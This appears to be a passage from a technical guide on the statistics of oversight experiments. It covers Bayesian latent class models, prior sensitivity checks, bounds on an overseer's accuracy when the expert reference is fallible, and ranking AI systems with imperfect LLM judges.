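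A further set of simulations compared the two-stratum model that assumes independent errors with one that allows the tests' errors to be correlated and has a prior favouring weak correlation. Both had flat priors on accuracy. When errors were uncorrelated, allowing for correlation roughly doubled the typical error, from 3.3 to 7.4 points. With a correlation of 0.125, the 80% intervals from the independence model contained the truth only 4% of the time, compared with 74% for the more flexible model. With a correlation of 0.25, those figures fell to 0% and 23%. The flexible model's intervals therefore reflected its uncertainty better, but only to a limited extent, and its estimates were never more accurate than the independence model's.

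### Choosing between strata and a better prior

In one of the four comments published with Gustafson's article, Jaeyong Lee objected that the theoretical part of this comparison kept the prior's influence in the one-stratum calculation but removed it from the two-stratum one. In another, Wesley Johnson and Timothy Hanson made the same point and considered the simulations that used the same prior in both models fairer. Johnson and Hanson had previously argued for finding a second population to identify the model. In their comment, they said they probably wouldn't go out of their way to create one, but would still use an obvious grouping, even if the groups' prevalences were within ten percentage points of each other.

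That advice seems sensible for oversight experiments too. In the earlier worked example, with prevalences of 80% and 40% and 400 items per stratum, estimating the expert's sensitivity from the verdicts alone gives a standard error of 0.04. A Beta(54, 6) prior has a standard deviation of 0.038, so the prior and the verdicts contribute about equally to the posterior. With prevalences of 65% and 55%, the standard error is 0.16, and the same prior supplies about 95% of the information. The model is identified in both cases, but in the second it behaves almost as if there were only one stratum.

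A researcher with a wide gap and thousands of items can use flat priors if accuracy is constant and errors are independent. With a narrow gap, testing the experts on 60 more items with known answers would probably improve the estimate more than labelling a few hundred extra answers. For cases in between, including the worked example, the prior needs the same checks as in a one-stratum design.

Gustafson also compared a prior with a single best guess in a different problem, estimating the effect of a predictor measured with error. The unknown was the ratio of the measurement error to the variation in the predictor, and its true value was 0.25. Fixing the ratio at 0.50 gave a typical error of 0.21 in the estimated effect, whose true size was 1. A flat prior from 0 to 1, which has the same mean, reduced the typical error to 0.06 because indirect learning ruled out the larger values. With a closer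 best guess of 0.30, the prior's advantage almost disappeared (0.064 compared with 0.056). A distribution is also safer than a single number for expert accuracy, because the verdicts can still rule out part of the distribution.

### Comparing the prior with the posterior

A quick check is to plot the prior and posterior of each unknown on the same axes. If the two curves for the expert's sensitivity nearly coincide, as they do in the pooled example, the sensitivity estimate is essentially the researcher's prior opinion.

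Gomez-Buendia, Pozo and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, reviewed 25 articles that used Bayesian latent class models to evaluate tuberculosis tests in animals. Among analyses with informative priors, they found a median overlap between prior and posterior of 61% for sensitivity and 30% for specificity. The data were evidently more informative about specificity, which makes sense because most animals in such studies are uninfected.

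The researcher needs to compare the expert's curves, because looking only at the overseer's can mislead. In the pooled example, the overseer's specificity has a flat prior and a 95% posterior interval from 0.60 to 0.79. The example has no sampling error, so the width of that interval comes entirely from the prior on the expert's sensitivity, even though the change from the flat prior looks like a successful measurement.

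The expert's posterior can differ greatly from the prior even when the data don't identify the expert's accuracy. With a flat prior, indirect learning alone moved the mean sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.85. Simulating larger data sets with the same proportions shows whether the accuracy is identified. If the expert's posterior keeps narrowing as the number of items grows, the verdicts identify the accuracy. If it settles at a fixed width, the result still depends on the prior.

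### Refitting with other priors

Lawrence Joseph, whose *Strongyloides* study used the same kind of model, questioned in a comment on Gustafson's article how crude the "crude" priors were. Beta(18, 4) puts 95% of its probability between 0.66 and 0.96, a range that excludes most of the possible values. Joseph recommended giving results for a family of priors, from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic that the available evidence allows. Others had proposed this approach for clinical trials.

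The table below shows how the result changes with the prior in the pooled example. Each prior in the table has the weight of 60 correct and 60 wrong test answers. The calculation assumes unlimited items with the same proportions, to separate the prior's effect from sampling error. The overseer's accuracy and the prevalence have flat priors.

| Correct answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers rejected (of 60) | Overseer accuracy, mean (95% interval) | Chance that the overseer is more accurate than the expert |
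|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 54 | 0.74 (0.72–0.78) | Under 1% |
| 54 | 51 | 0.78 (0.74–0.84) | 6% |
| 51 | 48 | 0.82 (0.76–0.90) | 46% |
| 48 | 45 | 0.87 (0.79–0.95) | 88% |

The intervals for the first and last priors do not overlap, although both priors describe experts whom many researchers would consider good. Publishing only one row would mislead readers about how much the experiment had established.

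The grid should vary sensitivity and specificity separately as well as together, since they affect different figures. It should also include lower means, not just wider distributions around the same mean, in case the experts do worse on the new items than on the test questions.

A common check is to replace the informative prior with a flat one. Gomez-Buendia and colleagues report that all 18 tuberculosis studies that tested their priors did this. It is a reasonable way to find out whether the prior matters in a well-identified model, but with one stratum it only compares the researcher's opinion with a less plausible one, that an expert is as likely to have a sensitivity of 0.75 as of 0.95.

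Using several priors also produces several answers, and readers may want one. Joseph suggested either averaging the results or reporting an interval wide enough to include all of them. In a rejoinder, Gustafson preferred to average the priors before the analysis, because indirect learning can change the weight each one should get. If the researcher in the pooled example gives equal weight to the priors in the second and last rows of the table, the pessimistic prior has about 58% of the weight after the analysis, even though both priors include expert accuracies that fit the counts perfectly. That shift depends on the flat priors for the overseer and the prevalence, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the experts are poor.

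### Finding where the conclusion changes

Sometimes a reader can judge a single threshold more easily than a grid. To find that threshold, the researcher chooses the conclusion that matters and works out the expert accuracy at which it would no longer hold.

Suppose the conclusion is that the expert is more accurate than the overseer. If the expert is equally good on correct and wrong answers, this holds as long as the expert's accuracy is above 82.4%. At 82.4% the two are equally accurate and, if their errors are independent, would agree on 0.824² + 0.176² = 71% of the items, the agreement rate in the pooled table. Anyone who thinks the expert might be right only 80% of the time should not accept the conclusion.

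Suppose a developer requires overseers to catch at least 70% of wrong answers, a specificity of 0.70. The overseer's implied specificity is 0.35 + 0.09 / (Se − 0.60), where Se is the expert's sensitivity, so it reaches 0.70 when Se is 0.857. The overseer therefore passes only if the experts reject at least about one in seven correct answers. The researcher can next look for better evidence of how often they do, for example by giving them more answers that are known to be correct.

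Researchers should choose which conclusion to test before they see the thresholds. Otherwise they could search for one that happens to hold under every prior they tried.

### Power-scaling

Refitting a model many times can be slow. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster check that reuses the draws from a single fit. It raises the prior to a power α, slightly above one to strengthen the prior or slightly below one to weaken it. To estimate the new posterior, the method weights each existing draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. Scaling the likelihood, the part of the model that contains the data, in the same way has roughly the effect of adding or removing observations.

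A Beta(a, b) distribution becomes Beta(αa − α + 1, αb − α + 1). With α = 2, Beta(54, 6) becomes Beta(107, 11), which has almost twice the weight and the same peak at 0.914. With α = 0.5, it becomes Beta(27.5, 3.5).

The method then measures how far each posterior moves. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest treating a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal distribution, a value of 0.05 means that doubling α shifts the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations or changes the standard deviation by about 30%.

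The pattern of results suggests a cause. If the posterior is sensitive to the data but barely to the prior, the data dominate. If it is sensitive to both, the prior and the data may conflict. In an example on predicting body fat, the coefficient for wrist size was sensitive to both. The researchers had given every coefficient the same prior, which was too narrow for wrist size, and switching to priors scaled to the data moved the estimate from −1.45 to −1.86. If the posterior is sensitive to the prior but barely to the data, the data contain little information about that quantity. Researchers can expect this last pattern for the expert's accuracy in a one-stratum design.

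If the posterior for the expert's sensitivity were identical to a normal prior, doubling α would reduce its standard deviation by 29%. An estimate that the data do not inform could therefore fall close to the warning threshold instead of far above it, so researchers should look at the pattern as well as whether a warning appears.

A more basic limitation for oversight experiments is that power-scaling cannot move a prior without also changing its shape, as Kallioinen and colleagues point out. No power of Beta(54, 6) peaks at 0.80, so the method can't show what happens if the experts are worse than expected. It also has no effect on flat priors. It works as a quick first check, for example on a model with many experts and strata, but it can't replace a grid of priors.

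The R package *priorsense* does these calculations, mainly for models fitted in Stan. Kallioinen and colleagues advise against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. A prior that came from testing the experts, for instance, reflects evidence, so a warning is a reason to report the prior's influence and re-examine the test rather than to weaken the prior.

### The range over all priors

A grid covers only the priors that somebody thought of. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, developed a method for economics that keeps a single prior for the part of the model that the data determine and allows every possible prior for the rest, given that part. The data will eventually outweigh the single prior but can never revise the others, which they call "unrevisable".

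For a single quantity such as the overseer's accuracy, the researcher finds the lowest and highest accuracy that would produce each draw of the identified part. The average of the lowest values and the average of the highest values are the two ends of the range of posterior means over all priors.

In the pooled example with unlimited items, the overseer's accuracy can be anything from 0.71 to 1, assuming that the expert is better than chance and the errors are independent. It is 0.71 if the expert is perfect. It is 1 if the expert has a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.66, in which case every disagreement is the expert's mistake.

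Giacomini and Kitagawa also define a *robust credible region*, an interval that has at least the stated probability under every prior in the class. With 800 items, the 95% region for the overseer's accuracy runs from about 0.68 to 1, so there is at least a 95% probability that the overseer judges more than about 68% of the answers correctly. This is a weak conclusion, but it holds whatever one believes about the experts, as long as one assumes they are better than chance.

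To measure how much of an interval's narrowness comes from the choice of prior, they divide the width of the ordinary interval by the width of the robust interval and subtract the result from 1. With unlimited items, the priors Beta(54, 6) and Beta(51, 9) give an ordinary interval 0.10 wide and a robust interval 0.29 wide, so the choice of prior removes about 65% of the range.

Allowing all priors is too cautious if everyone agrees on some limits. Suppose everyone agrees that the expert's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the specificity between 0.80 and 0.90, but not on where in those ranges the values lie. The overseer's accuracy is then between 0.74 and 0.81. The limits alone remove three quarters of the original range. This may be the most useful form of the result for many oversight experiments, because a panel is more likely to agree on limits than on a full prior.

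Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend publishing the robust results next to the ordinary Bayesian ones. In their example, on the effects of monetary policy, every 90% robust region they reported included zero. The restrictions that economists usually impose did not determine even the direction of the effect, and the choice of prior in a standard analysis could have hidden this.

### What a report must state

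Medical and veterinary researchers have a reporting standard for these models. *STARD-BLCM*, published in 2017, adapts a checklist for diagnostic studies to Bayesian latent class models. *Reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the changes, three of which apply directly to oversight experiments.

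A report must define the hidden status the model estimates. In a medical study, the tests might respond to an organism or to the body's reaction to it, and sensitivity means something different in each case. For AI answers, the report should specify whether "correct" means that the final answer is right, that the reasoning is also sound, or that the answer meets some other standard given to the raters. Otherwise the two raters may have judged different things.

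The report must also describe the model and its assumptions in detail. Kostoulas and colleagues cite a review in which 28% of studies using latent class models gave no evidence that they had verified their assumptions or that the model fitted adequately. In a one-stratum design, researchers can't use the verdicts to test conditional independence, so they have to justify it by how the experiment was run. They should report, for example, whether the expert saw the same AI assistance as the overseer.

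Finally, it must give the priors and the reasons for them, for both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. Kostoulas and colleagues consider this especially important when the model is not identified. A recent study of tests for a tapeworm in foxes and raccoon dogs, *Evaluation of detection methods for Echinococcus multilocularis in wild canids*, reports its priors briefly. It gives a beta distribution for the sensitivity and specificity of each test, such as Beta(4, 1) for every specificity, and cites expert opinion and earlier studies as the sources.

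Compliance has been uneven. Across the 25 studies they reviewed, Gomez-Buendia and colleagues judged 81% of the applicable checklist entries fulfilled, but only three studies explained how they chose their sample size. Seven did not test the effect of their priors. Five used only weak priors, and four of those evaluated well-established tests for which better information probably existed. Of the 14 studies published after the guideline, three supplied the checklist and another four reported following it.

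The *STARD-BLCM* page in the EQUATOR Network's library of health research reporting guidelines warns that such guidelines can show whether a manuscript is well reported but not whether the study is well designed. A study could follow the checklist, fully justify its prior, and still use experts who make the same mistakes as the overseers.

For an oversight experiment, the most valuable addition would be the four counts for every stratum. The counts for each stratum fit on one line and are all the data the basic model uses. With them, a reader who trusts the experts less than the researchers did can enter a different sensitivity and specificity and recalculate the overseer's accuracy in a few minutes. If the researchers publish only the final estimate, the reader has to accept their opinion of their own experts.

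## What can be concluded without knowing expert accuracy

Whatever the expert's accuracy is, the four counts set a lower limit on the overseer's accuracy and often show which of two oversight methods works better. Both results assume that the overseer's errors are independent of the expert's. Without that assumption, much less can be concluded from the counts.

### A lower limit on the overseer's accuracy

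We can set a minimum for the overseer's sensitivity and specificity the same way we did for the expert's in the pooled example. If errors are independent, the overseer's apparent sensitivity is a weighted average of Se and 1 − Sp. If the overseer also beats chance, Se is higher than 1 − Sp, so the true sensitivity is at least as high as the apparent one. The same holds for specificity.

Because the covariance between the verdicts is positive, it is enough to assume that the expert beats chance.

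The overseer's sensitivity must therefore be at least 0.80 and the specificity at least 0.575, which are their values if the expert is perfect. In the previous section's accuracy range of 0.71 to 1, the overseer's accuracy is 0.71 if the expert is perfect and 1 if the expert is right only 71% of the time.

Plain accuracy needs an extra check, because measured accuracy is a lower limit on true accuracy only if the overseer is right on at least half of the items the expert got wrong. The overseer loses credit when it avoids the expert's mistakes and gains credit when it repeats them. If their errors are independent, the condition holds whenever the overseer's sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.5, which the apparent values of 0.80 and 0.575 guarantee here.

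An overseer who accepts most answers can agree with the expert more often than they are right. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the overseer accepts 95% of the correct answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones. The expert accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the overseer is right on 62.5% of the items but agrees with the expert on 66.5%.

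A lower limit can show that an overseer is good enough, but never that an overseer is inadequate. The limit also has sampling error, so with 320 rejected answers, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the specificity is above about 0.53.

Pairs of expert labels can narrow the range from both sides, even if no item has three labels. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) gives formulas for each rater's sensitivity and specificity that use only the acceptance rates, the covariances and the prevalence. In the easier stratum, the covariance is 0.09 between two experts like the one in the example and 0.06 between the overseer and either expert. The prevalence must then be between 59% and 86%, because a lower value would put the experts' sensitivity above 1 and a higher value would put their specificity above 1. Within those limits, the overseer's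 Youden index is between 0.41 and 0.58, compared with a range of 0.32 to 1 when there is only one expert.

### Comparing two protocols

Many experiments compare two protocols, such as overseers working with and without an AI assistant. Suppose the overseer in the worked example had AI help, and that without it the overseer's Se and Sp would be 0.75 and 0.55. Over all 800 items, the covariance with the expert's verdicts is 0.09 with help and 0.054 without. Each covariance is π(1 − π) times the Youden indices of the overseer and the expert. The prevalence and the expert are the same in both protocols, so they cancel when one covariance is divided by the other:

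0.054 / 0.09 = 0.6.

The unaided overseer's Youden index is therefore 0.6 times the aided overseer's, whatever the expert's accuracy. The true values are 0.30 for the unaided overseer and 0.50 for the aided one.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) uses the same relationship to rank any number of raters by balanced accuracy, based on the covariances between them. Balanced accuracy is the average of Se and Sp, so it gives the same order as the Youden index.

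Scoring both protocols as if the expert were perfect also gives the right ratio, because it shrinks both Youden indices by the same factor, to 0.225 and 0.375. Plain accuracy can rank protocols in the wrong order. Suppose one protocol has Se 0.95 and Sp 0.45, and another has Se 0.75 and Sp 0.77. Their true accuracies are 75.0% and 75.8%, but they agree with the expert on 70.2% and 69.6% of the items, so the worse protocol seems better. Their apparent Youden indices, 0.30 and 0.39, are in the right order.

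*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) cites a later proof by Menon and colleagues of a related result about training classifiers. Among measures that depend only on the two error rates, balanced error is the only one for which the best classifier on the noisy labels is also the best on the true ones, whatever the noise rates and prevalence. This requires all items with the same true status to be equally likely to be mislabeled. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the result fails when that likelihood varies from item to item.

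The ratio requires each protocol's errors to be independent of the expert's, but not of the other protocol's. Both protocols can therefore use the same AI assistant, even though sharing one would invalidate the three-label formulas. Accuracy can also vary between strata, because researchers can calculate the ratio separately in each one. But the protocols must judge the same items or random samples from the same pool. If one protocol judged only the easier stratum and the other only the harder one, π(1 − π) would be 0.16 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and the ratio would overstate the second protocol's performance relative to the first by a factor of 1.5.

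Estimating the ratio precisely requires a fairly large sample. With 800 items, and assuming the two protocols' errors are also independent of each other, the 95% interval around 0.6 runs from about 0.43 to 0.84. That is enough to show that the assistant helps, but not by how much.

The main danger is that one protocol shares more errors with the expert than the other. If errors were independent, the unaided overseer would repeat about 34 of the expert's 96 mistakes. If that number rose above 62 while the overseer's accuracy stayed the same, the covariance would exceed 0.09 and the unaided overseer would seem better than the aided one. If both protocols share errors with the expert equally, their order stays the same but the difference looks smaller. For example, adding 0.03 to both covariances changes the ratio from 0.6 to 0.7.

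Parisi and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a "cartel" of raters who all try to match the same target instead of the truth. The covariance between two members' ratings depends on how closely they follow the target, not on how accurate the target is. Experts and overseers who rely on the same AI model could behave like this without intending to. A protocol that made overseers follow the model more closely would then raise their scores even if the model was often wrong.

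### Ranking AI systems with one fallible expert

Researchers may instead want to rank AI systems by how often they answer correctly, or to compare protocols by the quality of their final answers, as in sandwiching. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies when an imperfect judge can give the right ranking. The judges in the paper are AI models, but the theory applies equally to human experts.

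A single judge that only accepts or rejects answers is enough to rank systems by accuracy, provided it is better than chance and has the same Se and Sp for every system. It accepts a share πJ + (1 − Sp) of each system's answers. This share increases with π, so the system with the highest share of accepted answers also has the highest share of correct ones. The judge's accuracy can be unknown and quite low. The ranking doesn't require independent errors, because there is only one judge. The ratio of covariances within one stratum does require independent errors, but it allows accuracy to differ across strata.

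The relative distances between systems' true accuracies can also be determined. If the expert accepts 75%, 60% and 45% of three systems' answers, the middle system is halfway between the other two in true accuracy.

An AI judge may be biased towards its own answers. Vossler and colleagues show that two judges and at least four systems, including the judges, are then enough to compare the systems, if each judge is consistent towards all systems other than itself. The two systems that aren't judges provide a common scale, and each judge places the other's answers on it.

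With three or more grades, constant accuracy no longer guarantees the right ranking, however many judges there are. Suppose answers score 0 if wrong, 1 if partly correct and 2 if correct, and a judge gives these grades:

| System | Wrong | Partly correct | Correct | Average if the judge is perfect | Average if the judge marks one in five correct answers as partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
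| A | 14% | 70% | 16% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Both explanations fit the grades perfectly but rank the systems in opposite orders. An unknown error rate can only stretch or shift the systems' scale when there are two grades, but it can change the relative value of the grades when there are three.

Merging the grades into accept and reject afterwards may not help. If a judge accepts partly correct answers more often than wrong ones, the judge's specificity depends on the proportion of each, which differs between systems.

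When the judge's accuracy differs between systems, the ranking is guaranteed to be right at every possible prevalence only if the judge accepts at least as large a share of the better system's correct answers, and of its wrong answers, as it does of the other system's. The leniency towards capable agents that Li found in AI judges of code would therefore exaggerate the gap between agents but not reverse it, provided the judges were equally lenient towards correct patches. Extra strictness towards the better system can reverse the ranking. Suppose the better system's answers are correct 60% of the time and a rival's 55%. If the judge has Se 0.85 and Sp 0.90 on the better system but Se 0.90 and Sp 0.85 on the rival, it accepts 55% of the better system's answers and 56% of the rival's, so the rival seems better.

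### How robust the rankings were on five benchmarks

Vossler and colleagues tested their method on five benchmarks. On GPQA, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, they ranked 19 AI models with two deliberately imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. On SummEval and MTBench, they used existing sets of models and compared the results with human ratings.

Their Bayesian model has one setting for how much a judge's behaviour may vary between systems and another for how good the judges are expected to be. Changing the second had almost no effect on the rankings. The table shows how closely the ranking matched the original under the largest relaxation they tested of the assumption that accuracy is constant. It also shows how often 95% intervals for a system's rank contained its true rank, both for the Bayesian method and for a bootstrap that treats the judges' scores as correct.

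| Benchmark | Task | Correlation with original ranking | Coverage, Bayesian | Coverage, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Science questions | Above 0.95 | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU Pro | Professional knowledge | 0.77 | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | 0.86 | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | Summaries | Above 0.95 | 92% | 73% |
| MTBench | Conversations | Above 0.95 | 100% | 100% |

The number of grades did not determine which rankings were robust. MMLU Pro answers are either right or wrong, but its ranking changed the most. MTBench has several grades, but its few systems had scores far enough apart that the judges' errors hardly affected the ranking. On Omni-MATH, many systems had similar scores, so small changes in the assumed error rates could reorder them.

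The Bayesian intervals were much more reliable than the bootstrap's, though the 74% on Omni-MATH is well short of 95%. The "true" scores on that benchmark are also less certain, because they came from AI judges that were given a reference solution. The rankings improved less. The Bayesian ranking correlated slightly less with the truth than a simple average of the judges' scores did on GPQA (0.916 vs. 0.922), but more on MMLU Pro (0.940 vs. 0.884).

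In two further tests, the results depended on what the analysis assumed about the judges. When the team changed most of the unfavourable scores that judges gave to models from their own family, the correlation on GPQA was 0.70, or 0.81 if the analysis allowed for self-preference. When the team used a prior that did not require better answers to get better grades, the model produced the mirror solution on MMLU Pro, which nearly reversed the ranking (correlation −0.89).

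### When errors may be shared

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers AI raters whose errors may be linked in any way. If nothing is known about the raters' accuracy, their verdicts give no information about what share of answers is correct. The raters might all agree because they are responding to something unrelated to correctness, such as a confident tone. Assuming that raters are at least as likely to accept correct answers as wrong ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. A 95% interval for the share of correct answers that allowed for every such possibility would have to run from 0% to 100% at least nine times out of ten.

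Outside evidence about a rater's accuracy limits the possible values of the prevalence, the share of answers that are correct. If a rater accepts a share m of the answers and has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, the prevalence is between (m + b − 1)/b and m/a. In the pooled example, the expert accepts 60% of the answers. If the expert's sensitivity and specificity are at least 0.85, between 53% and 71% of the answers are correct.

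Chen and colleagues applied these limits to 1,000 texts labelled by experts and by three AI models. The experts labelled 65% of them toxic. GPT-4's verdicts and measured accuracy limited the possible toxic share to between 50% and 71%. Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2, which were less accurate, did not narrow this range. If the researchers had kept only the number of models that called each text toxic, the range would have been 35% to 73%. An oversight experiment should therefore publish each rater's verdicts instead of vote totals.

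The overseer's accuracy has equally simple limits, which hold however the overseer's errors are related to the expert's. In the pooled example, the overseer agrees with the expert on 71% of the items, and the expert is wrong on 12%. The overseer's true accuracy is therefore between 59%, if the overseer repeats all of the expert's mistakes, and 83%, if the overseer is right on all of the items the expert gets wrong.

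In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives the narrowest possible limits for sensitivity and specificity separately. The expert's known error rates imply that 432 of the 480 answers the expert accepted are correct, as are 48 of the 320 the expert rejected. The overseer accepted 384 of the answers the expert accepted. Only 48 of the expert's accepted answers are wrong, so at least 336 of those 384 must be correct. The overseer also accepted 136 of the answers the expert rejected, of which between 0 and 48 could be correct. In total, the overseer accepted between 336 and 432 of the 480 correct answers, so sensitivity is between 0.70 and 0.90. Specificity is between 0.425 and 0.725. The two rise together because each additional correct answer among the overseer's 520 acceptances means one fewer wrong answer among them.

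Earlier researchers had argued informally that "highly correlated" errors make a test look better than it is. Obradović defines this correlation precisely as a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. If this holds for both correct and wrong answers in the pooled example, the overseer's accuracy is between 0.59 and 0.71. The measured score of 0.71 is then the highest possible accuracy, whereas it was the lowest when errors were independent. A researcher who doesn't know whether overseers usually repeat the experts' mistakes therefore can't tell whether the measured score is too high or too low.

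These limits can still be informative. Obradović applied them to a rapid COVID-19 test, which the manufacturer had compared with PCR tests in 460 people with symptoms. The rapid test missed 18 of the 117 people who were positive by PCR, an apparent miss rate of 15.4%. Obradović assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, which implies 130 infections. The rapid test found 99 of the infections that PCR found, and at most five more, because only five people tested positive on the rapid test but negative by PCR. The true miss rate was therefore between 20% and 23.9%.

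The range is narrow because the reference had no false positives and the rapid test rarely found anything that PCR had missed. Conditions would be similar with experts who almost never accept a wrong answer, but they are less favourable in the worked example. With the previous section's limits on the expert (sensitivity 0.85 to 0.95, specificity 0.80 to 0.90), dropping the independence assumption widens the range for the overseer's accuracy from 0.74–0.81 to 0.54–0.88.

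Comparisons between protocols also become less certain. The aided overseer agrees with the expert on 568 items and the unaided one on about 507, a lead of 61. The lead depends only on items where the two protocols give different verdicts, and each of these that the expert wrongly decides in the aided overseer's favour inflates it by two. The lead would therefore disappear if 31 of the expert's 96 mistakes were of this kind and none favoured the unaided overseer. If the expert made at most 30 mistakes in 800 items, an accuracy of about 96%, the aided overseer would certainly be ahead, whichever items the mistakes fell on. For rankings that remain uncertain, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting all the ranks each system could hold instead of a single order.

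## Where to spend additional expert labels

Suppose the team in the worked example has one expert label and one overseer label on each of its 800 items, and money for about 100 more expert judgements. It could have a second expert add a third label to 100 of the items. It could extend the two-stratum design by having the expert label 100 more items that the overseer has judged. It could pay for careful adjudication of a few items to settle their true status. Or it could have the expert judge 100 answers whose true status is already known.

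### What 100 judgements buy

If 60 of the known answers are correct and 40 are wrong, the standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 60) = 0.04 for the expert's sensitivity (Se) and √(0.85 × 0.15 / 40) = 0.06 for the specificity (Sp). The two-stratum design needs 800 items to measure the expert that precisely, because it infers each item's true status from two fallible verdicts instead of checking the expert's verdicts against known answers.

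The experiment is meant to measure the overseer, though, so the table gives the standard error of the overseer's specificity after each purchase. In the middle column, the team has all 800 items but treats them as one stratum unless the row is labeled otherwise. In the last column, the team has only the 400 easier items.

| Purchase | All 800 items | Only the 400 easier items |
|---|---|---|
| Expert verdicts on 60 correct and 40 wrong known answers | 0.052 | 0.131 |
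| Adjudication of 50 random items, at two judgements each | 0.051 | 0.097 |
| Third label on 100 random items | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| Expert labels on 100 new items, with a two-stratum analysis | 0.044 (50 in each stratum) | 0.089 (all from the harder stratum) |

These figures assume that errors are independent, accuracy is constant, adjudicators are perfect, and items with known answers are as hard to judge as the rest. The third label comes from a second expert, whose accuracy may differ from the first's. If the team can assume that the two experts are equally accurate, 0.064 falls to 0.057.

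The lowest of these standard errors, 0.044, is only slightly below the 0.047 the team already had from its two strata. If the team trusts the strata, verdicts on known answers are a better choice, since adding them to the two-stratum analysis lowers the standard error to 0.040. If it doesn't, known answers and adjudication are about equally good. That comparison depends on how many judgements adjudication takes per item. At three per item, the team could adjudicate only 33 items, and the standard error would be 0.060.

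If the team has only the easier items, known answers are the worst thing to buy. Few answers to these items are wrong, so even a small error in the value used for the expert's sensitivity matters a lot. The team would do better to buy labels on harder items, if it can find some that the raters judge as well as the easier ones.

A team that only wants to know which of two protocols is better may not need to relabel items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones. The result holds only under particular assumptions about comparisons with two outcomes.

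### Known answers have to resemble the rest

Suppose the expert accepts 95% of the known correct answers but only 90% of the correct answers in the experiment. The pooled counts would then give an overseer specificity of 0.61 instead of 0.65. More test items would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) requires that test questions with known answers have certain answers and the same format and distribution as the other items. It suggests using between a few tens and a hundred of them. In oversight experiments the two requirements conflict, because items with certain answers are often easier than the rest. Researchers can create answers known to be wrong by planting errors in correct ones, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than an AI's own errors.

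Another problem with repeating a small set of test questions is that workers can recognise and flag them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). The paper cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, which is 28 for 800 labels. If 11 of those 28 questions had wrong answers, the standard error of the expert's specificity would be 0.11, too large to be of much use here.

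The rule comes from tasks such as estimating a product's price. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also studied estimates of continuous quantities in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, where they used test questions to improve the crowd's combined answer. An oversight experiment has to estimate the error rates themselves, which takes more questions.

If possible, the overseer should judge the known answers too. Overseer judgements are usually cheaper than expert labels, and with verdicts from both the expert and the overseer, the 100 known answers are about as informative as 100 perfectly adjudicated items. This would reduce the 0.052 in the table to about 0.04.

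### When the expert and the overseer share errors

We can know the expert's accuracy without knowing whether the overseer makes the same mistakes. Suppose their errors have a covariance of 0.03 among both correct and wrong answers, as in the earlier example. Even if we knew the expert's accuracy exactly, the correction would give an overseer specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.65.

Adjudicated items don't have this weakness, because researchers can score the overseer directly against the adjudicated labels. But the estimates would be less precise. A random sample of 50 items would include about 20 wrong answers, so the estimate of the overseer's specificity would have a standard error of 0.11. The team could also use these items to estimate how often the two raters make the same mistake, and then correct the estimates from the other 750 items.

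Albert and Dodd examined this kind of mixed design in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to an NIH summary, they found that establishing the true answer for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the model's assumptions about shared errors.

Their simulations gave all six tests the same accuracy. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, let accuracy vary between tests for schistosomiasis. They concluded that when few people are infected, researchers need some cases with a known true status to reduce the bias in estimated sensitivity and specificity. Estimates of the overseer's specificity have the same problem when the AI is rarely wrong.

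### Sample sizes with two and three tests

Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, calculated how much a third test reduces the number of subjects a study needs. They wanted a 95% interval no wider than 0.10, or roughly ±0.05. Since researchers don't know in advance what data they will get, the calculation considers all the data sets that their priors make plausible, and there are three ways to define "enough":

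- **Average length:** 95% intervals are at most 0.10 wide on average.
- **Average coverage:** intervals exactly 0.10 wide contain at least 95% of the posterior probability on average.
- **Modified worst outcome:** an interval 0.10 wide contains at least 95% of the posterior probability in 95% of the possible data sets, not just on average.

One set of calculations concerns the sensitivity of a new test, which corresponds to the overseer. The new test's accuracy and the prevalence have flat priors. The other tests correspond to experts whose accuracy is roughly known. With 95% probability, a "good" test has a sensitivity and specificity between 0.85 and 0.95, and a "moderate" test has them between 0.60 and 0.80.

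| Second test | Third test | Two tests, average length | Three tests, average length | Three tests, average coverage | Three tests, worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Good | Infinite | 2,120 | 4,777 | 30,000 |
| Moderate | Good sensitivity, moderate specificity | Infinite | 4,233 | 11,236 | 67,500 |
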